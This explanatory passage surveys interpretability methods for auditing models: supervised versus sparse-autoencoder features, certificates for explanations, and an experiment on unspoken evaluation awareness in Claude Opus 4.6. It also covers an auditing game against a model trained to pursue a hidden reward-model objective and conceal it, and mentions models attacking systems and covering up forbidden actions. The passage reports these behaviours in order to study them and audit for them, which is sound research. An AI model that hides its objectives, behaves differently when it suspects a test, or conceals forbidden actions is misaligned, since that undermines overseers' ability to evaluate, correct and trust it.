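DAS learns its directions by training on interchange interventions, which the benchmark also uses to score it. SAEs are trained only to reconstruct activations sparsely, without any information about the algorithm, so part of DAS's lead must come from supervision. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this and call the DAS score a "skyline", a reference level for unsupervised methods.

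The objection doesn't explain why SAE features do worse than neurons. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose which SAE features, neurons or principal components to swap, using the same causal test as DAS. The supervision was therefore the same for all three, and only the available features differed. The mask has to choose from a very large dictionary of SAE features, which could put SAEs at a disadvantage on the multiple-choice task, which had only about 100 examples. But RAVEL and addition had tens of thousands of training examples, and SAE features did no better there.

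Supervision also comes in several forms. Makelov and colleagues' supervised dictionary was a set of averages computed using labels, with no training on interventions, and it was enough for precise control on their task. The TopK SAEs that nearly matched it used no labels, but they had three advantages that an SAE trained on ordinary text lacks. The researchers trained them on prompts for the task, allowed three active features because the task has three attributes, and chose the edits by comparing them with the target activation.

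More supervision has continued to raise scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. The only team to enter this part submitted two versions of DAS with non-linear steps in training. On Llama, the simpler version raised the average IIA from 75 to 84 for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 for its country, but it scored 53 on the carry, where DAS scored 54. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves rather than find it in the model. A higher ranking is therefore uncertain evidence of a better explanation until someone runs the same methods on randomised models or with absurd targets.

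The comparison could also be made fairer by training SAEs for causal effects. Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's training objective that rewards features with causal effects, using tokens from the same sequence as weak supervision. In their artificial languages, this often produced features that were both interpretable and causally effective. Success on the same kind of intervention would then not be independent evidence, so such an SAE would need to be tested on interventions its training did not include.

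How much the objection matters depends on what the features are for. Someone who already knows the variable and has labelled examples should probably use a supervised method, whether or not the comparison was fair. An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no labelled examples of it, and so can't train DAS to find it. The auditor can at least get candidates from SAEs, although nothing in these results suggests that a candidate's reconstruction score would show whether it affects the model's behaviour.

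## What it would take to certify an explanation of safety-relevant behaviour

A sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder (NLA) may give an auditor a plausible account of why a model behaved well in a safety test. A developer who relies on that account to decide whether to release the model needs to know exactly what the evidence supports and how likely the account is to be wrong. A certificate is evidence that an explanation holds for a stated behaviour and set of inputs, within a stated tolerance and level of confidence.

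### The parts of a certificate

In the blackmail test, an auditor might want to certify that Claude Opus 4.6 declined because it believed the scenario was a test. The certificate would need six parts:

1. The claim: a certain subspace at a certain layer records whether the model believes this is a test, and the model's decision depends on that record.
2. The behaviour: declining to threaten the engineer.
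3. The inputs covered: for example, every scenario that a particular program can generate by varying the names, the company and the secret.
4. The tolerance: the network and the proposed algorithm disagree on at most 5% of swaps.
5. The confidence: the procedure would wrongly issue such a certificate at most 5% of the time.
6. Other causes: evidence that nothing else, such as a general refusal to blackmail anyone, would have produced the same results.

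The reconstruction and intervention criteria supply different parts of this list.

| Part | Reconstruction score | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The explanation carries enough information to rebuild a state | The state plays the role of a variable in a stated algorithm |
| Behaviour | None, or predicting text in general | Whatever the algorithm outputs |
| Inputs | Usually a sample of ordinary text | The pairs of base and source that the researcher chose |
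| Tolerance | Fraction of variance explained (FVE) or loss recovered | Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) |
| Confidence | Calculable from the sample | Calculable from the sample |
| Other causes | Not tested | Tested only if they predict different answers on the chosen pairs |

No reconstruction score can certify the claim about Claude, because the claim is about a decision. Interchange interventions are the right kind of evidence, but a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't fully establish that a model relies on the variable being tested. In Llama, for instance, swapping the carry variable had the predicted effect nearly every time, although Llama did not seem to rely on it.

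The usual confidence calculations also cover only sampling variation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a study in which different groups of neuroscientists got different results from the same data and research question. A 95% interval calculated by any one group would not have reflected that disagreement.

### How much a run of successes can show

Suppose an explanation predicts the model's response correctly in n independent tests. If it is actually wrong in a proportion p of cases, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any p that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest p that remains possible is the solution of

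(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The tests must also be independent, and a thousand slight rewordings of one scenario are closer to one test than to a thousand.

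More seriously, the limit applies only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the tests. Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, but 1% of real conversations are unlike anything in the tests. The explanation could fail in all of those conversations, so the limit for real use is about 1.1%, and more tests of the same kind can't bring it below 1%. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the sample may not represent real use at all. This evaluation awareness is itself a behaviour that auditors want to explain, and it could also undermine their certificates for other behaviours.

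### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believes a scenario is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief, and checked whether their NLA's reports of it changed in the same direction.

For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's response, generated an NLA explanation at each, and had a grading model look for signs of evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the grading model found signs of it in at least one explanation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

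They first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. In 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its programming tool, Claude Code, the model counted as aware of being tested in only two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's written output never mentioned a test. With only two positives in 50 transcripts, however, the 95% interval for the ordinary rate runs from 0.5% to 14%, so a rate slightly above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence that awareness is more common there than in ordinary use.

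The second manipulation was steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues calculated the difference, at every layer, between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and those on a matched control prompt. Adding this difference while the model worked increased the NLA's reports of awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced them.

For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a laboratory. Reports of awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

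The measure did poorly on the blackmail test, where it flagged fewer transcripts than could be flagged from the model's own words. This is partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even at tokens right beside an open mention of the test, the explanations did not mention awareness of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

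They conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept only that some state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use. A state that recorded that a prompt looks artificial, or is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to all three manipulations in the same way.

The realism edits are especially open to this objection because they change how artificial a prompt looks. Steering is less so, because the direction came from a statement about testing. But the researchers added that direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA's reports may simply reflect the inserted direction. The drop in reports after subtracting the direction is better evidence that the unaltered activations contained something similar. Even then, "this is a test" and "this looks artificial" may well share part of a direction, because the two often occur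 together in training text.

### A swap that could separate the two readings

To separate looking artificial from being taken for a test, an auditor needs prompts in which only one of the two is true. The base prompt would be the blackmail scenario, which looks artificial and is presumably taken for a test by the model. One source prompt would look just as artificial but contain convincing evidence of real use, such as a clumsy form letter from an actual customer. Another would read naturally but make clear that the conversation was a test. The auditor would then replace the base prompt's activations in the suspected subspace with those from each source in turn.

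| Source | If the subspace records "this is a test" | If it records "this looks artificial" |
|---|---|---|
| Looks artificial, clearly real | The model acts as it would with a real engineer | No change |
| Looks natural, clearly a test | No change | The model acts as it would on a natural-looking prompt |

This design is simple but demanding. The auditor must first find the subspace, preferably using other scenarios. The sources must also produce the intended beliefs, but a model that already suspects a test may take an assurance that everything is real as further evidence of one. The swap must cover every position that carries the information, because otherwise the model can recover the suspicion at later tokens by attending to the original prompt.

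The behaviour must also be able to change. If Opus 4.6 would refuse to blackmail anyone under any circumstances, neither swap will have an effect, and the auditor will learn that the subspace doesn't control this decision but not what the subspace records. Measuring a second output would help, such as the model's answer to "Is this an evaluation?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that such a question lets a model draw new conclusions from the whole prompt, and that the answer depends on the model's honesty, so it would only supplement the behavioural test.

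The auditor would also need enough runs to detect rare behaviour. If a swap raised the rate of blackmail from zero to 5%, it would take about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing any blackmail. The auditor would still need to control for parasite features by checking whether the same search can make the subspace determine something absurd.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Model organisms avoid the problem of unobservable beliefs because researchers know what they planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. (A reward model is a network that grades another model's answers during training.)

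Earlier researchers had first trained this organism on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others could harm users, such as an aversion to telling them to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the organism to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

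The auditor was an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could talk to the organism and use various combinations of tools. It won only if its final report established that the organism knew about the biases of reward models as a documented phenomenon, not just that it had odd habits. Agents with an NLA sometimes won without any access to the organism's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. The agent typically prompted the organism to show one of its habits, then read the NLA's explanations of the response. Some of these explanations described the habit as a known reward-model bias.

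NLAs also raised the win rate for agents that could search all of the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because those agents found the invented paper almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected the habits.

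This is good evidence that an NLA can lead an auditor to a hidden objective, and the organism's known objective made it possible to check the answer. There are several reasons to doubt that the success rate would carry over to a flaw that nobody planted:

- The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the objective behind them. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know which layer to choose.
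- The organism had read documents that named and described its own flaw. An objective that emerged by accident may have no such description for an NLA to repeat.
- Every run used the same organism. Repeating the audit a thousand times would measure the success rate on this flaw very precisely and reveal almost nothing about the next one.

The 3/n limit applies here with n as the number of organisms. To show that a method misses fewer than 10% of hidden objectives, researchers would need to test it on about 30 organisms with independently chosen objectives and find no misses. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of objective that people think of planting. An auditing game can certify only a tool's track record, which is a reason to take its suggestions seriously but does not confirm any particular suggestion about a production model.

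### Certifying the result of an intervention test

Three proposals published between June and September 2026 try to make parts of a certificate exact. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity deals with tolerance and confidence. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test, such as whether the network and the algorithm agree. The researcher then certifies the average score over the two distributions.

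If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and 5,000 tests give a margin of 0.019.

That margin is invalid if the researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they look good, because with enough checks a misleadingly high average will probably turn up. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every n simultaneously. The simplest version divides the permitted error, δ = 5%, among all possible stopping points, giving the nth one a share of 6δ/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to δ. Allowing for these repeated checks widens the margin at 5,000 tests to 0.046.

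A cleverer version uses imaginary bets to test each possible value m of the true average. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method rejects m if the gambler reaches 20 units. When the scores hardly vary, the method rejects wrong values quickly, and in Asiaee's experiments this reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

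In one experiment, the explanation was a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test swapped the activations of a random selection of these neurons between two images. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, agreement was only 69%. Because agreement depends on how the researcher chose the interventions, a certificate is meaningless without that information.

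Asiaee also certified circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The method restored a circuit's normal activations in a run on a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. A circuit with 13 attention heads recovered an estimated 97%, and Asiaee needed 102 tests to certify that it recovered at least 90%. But a circuit with three heads passed the same threshold after 110 tests. Both certificates can be valid, so neither shows that its circuit is the whole mechanism.

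The method also allows researchers to search for failures while they measure. They can draw, say, 70% of interventions from the declared distribution and 30% from wherever they expect trouble, then weight each result to correct for how often they sampled it. This keeps the average unbiased, but the weighting can obscure rare failures that matter for safety. If an intervention has a share of 1 in 10,000 in the declared distribution and receives all of the extra 30%, each failure on it gets a weight of about 1/3,000, compared with 1 under ordinary sampling. The auditor should report such failures separately because they will barely change the certified average.

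Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate, not the choice of what to estimate. For example, it would certify the score of Llama's supposed carry variable.

### A certificate for reconstructions

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a certificate for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They ask whether one can use the SAE's reconstruction to bound a model's average loss on new text.

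They first run the SAE on a set of calibration texts and collect every feature that appears among the k most active ones. The spliced model may then use only features from this pool. The bound is

L(model) ≤ L(spliced) + ε + Δη

where L is average loss on new text, ε is the average difference in loss that the reconstruction causes, η is the probability that a new text calls for a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. (They mix each prediction with a little uniform guessing, since a loss could otherwise be infinite.) The auditor measures the first three terms on the right on N fresh texts and adds a margin for sampling error, again from Hoeffding's inequality.

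Suppose the spliced model's loss is 5 bits per token, ε is 0.3, η is 1% and Δ is about 19 bits. With 10,000 texts, the sampling margins add roughly 0.8 bits, so the bound is 5 + 0.3 + (0.01 × 19) + 0.8, or about 6.3 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a bound as informative if it is lower than the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens, which is 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. They obtained informative bounds for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama, later layers were much easier to certify than early ones.

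That is a very low bar, since a model that had learned only which words are common would clear it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also acknowledge that measuring the model's loss directly gives a tighter bound. Using the SAE is still useful because the separate terms show where information is lost. But all of them are averages, so a missing trigger would be as invisible in them as in loss recovered. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive faithfulness and make none about the causal role of any feature.

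### Controls without the variable's identity

The remaining proposal concerns other causes, which the two statistical certificates leave out. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what actually caused the answer. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question preceded by a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the expert.

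The explanation might still use the expert's sentence internally without naming it. Researchers usually support a claim like this with three kinds of evidence. Eftekharizadeh pairs each kind with a control that changes the identity of the variable and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

| Evidence | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Those components matter for any fluent text | Equally important components of the same kind |
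| Activations moved from the answer to the explanation change the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert endorsed a different option |
| A direction predicts which option the expert endorsed, and editing it has an effect | The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels | A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels |

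Only the difference between the real effect and the control's effect counts as evidence for the variable. In one case, a direction predicted the endorsed option with an R² of 0.95, and editing it had the largest effect in the study. That effect was clearly larger than the effect of editing a random direction with matched geometry, the control most researchers would have run. But editing a direction fitted to shuffled labels produced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had endorsed.

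None of the three models passed. A fourth model passed one test based on swapped activations, but Eftekharizadeh reports two alternative explanations for the pass. The real and control edits differed in size, and the swap changed both which option the expert named and whether that option matched the model's answer.

Under this standard, a failed test shows only that the explanation has not been established, because the model may use the variable elsewhere or in a non-linear form. If an auditor looked for a subspace that recorded "this is a test" and found none that beat the control, it would be wrong to certify that the model did not represent the situation as a test.

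The same control would work for the steering experiment on Opus 4.6. The researchers could shuffle the labels on a set of test and non-test prompts, calculate a direction from the shuffled groups, and check how much edits of equal size along that direction changed the NLA's reports. They would also need artificial-looking prompts in both groups, since shuffling can't separate two properties that always occur together.

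### Proofs built on explanations

A proof removes the need to sample inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy over every possible input (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024).

Suppose a network must output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. One valid proof is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, which requires no understanding of the network. An explanation can make the proof much shorter. If the network works by attending most strongly to the largest number and copying it, a computer can check how strongly each number attracts attention compared with each smaller one. These few thousand comparisons cover all the inputs. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism,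 and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

The difficulty comes from what the explanation leaves out. A simple description of a matrix of parameters never fits exactly, and the remainder looks like noise. If 100 such errors each contribute +0.01 or −0.01 at random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the case in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. These allowances build up from one step of the computation to the next, until the bound is too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues call the problem compounding structureless errors.

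Their networks had a single layer of attention and no multilayer perceptron (MLP). Yip, Agrawal and colleagues later extended the approach to the MLP of a one-layer network trained on clock arithmetic, in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to run, and the worst-case allowances would have to pass through dozens of layers.

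A proof also needs a precise definition of the behaviour, which exists for "outputs the largest number" but not for "does not blackmail anyone". Where a proof is possible, it covers every input, including rare triggers, unlike an average over samples.

### Full understanding or targeted checks

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards explanations this complete. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried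 to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents need to be investigated, and the investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems, with progress measured on concrete tasks. Their motivating example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that the model's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Anthropic steered the model against evaluation awareness to find out whether it was simply recognising the tests. Checking this one hypothesis didn't require a full account of how Sonnet makes decisions.

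*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of mechanistic understanding, arguing that it is most valuable when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, as it would if the model were scheming. The essay compares having this understanding to using a debugger on a faulty program instead of adding print statements. It also points to circuits that have become simpler and more rigorously faithful.

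Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives another reason for optimism in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata thinks that the field misread the evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. On this view, developing ever more sophisticated reconstruction objectives was largely a detour, and researchers should study the network's own neurons and test explanations of them with many automated experiments. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, explanations would no longer depend on a substitute dictionary, but researchers would still have to intervene on a readable neuron to test its explanation before anyone could certify what it does.

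A commenter on the DeepMind post complains of a "marginalist mindset" in AI safety, in which whole areas of research no longer aim at something that could solve misalignment. The comment is not mainly about pragmatic interpretability, but its author thinks that work done under that name could fail in the same way.

A developer who has to make a decision this month can realistically use only targeted checks, because nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large model. The swap between "this is a test" and "this looks artificial" is one such check, and it would be informative without a complete theory of Opus 4.6. But a targeted check needs a hypothesis, and all six parts of a certificate describe a claim that somebody has already thought to make. They would therefore miss an objective that no person or tool has suggested. Defenders of full understanding are right that only a complete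 account of the mechanism could rule out such an objective, though the largest networks for which anyone has come close to a complete account are still very small.
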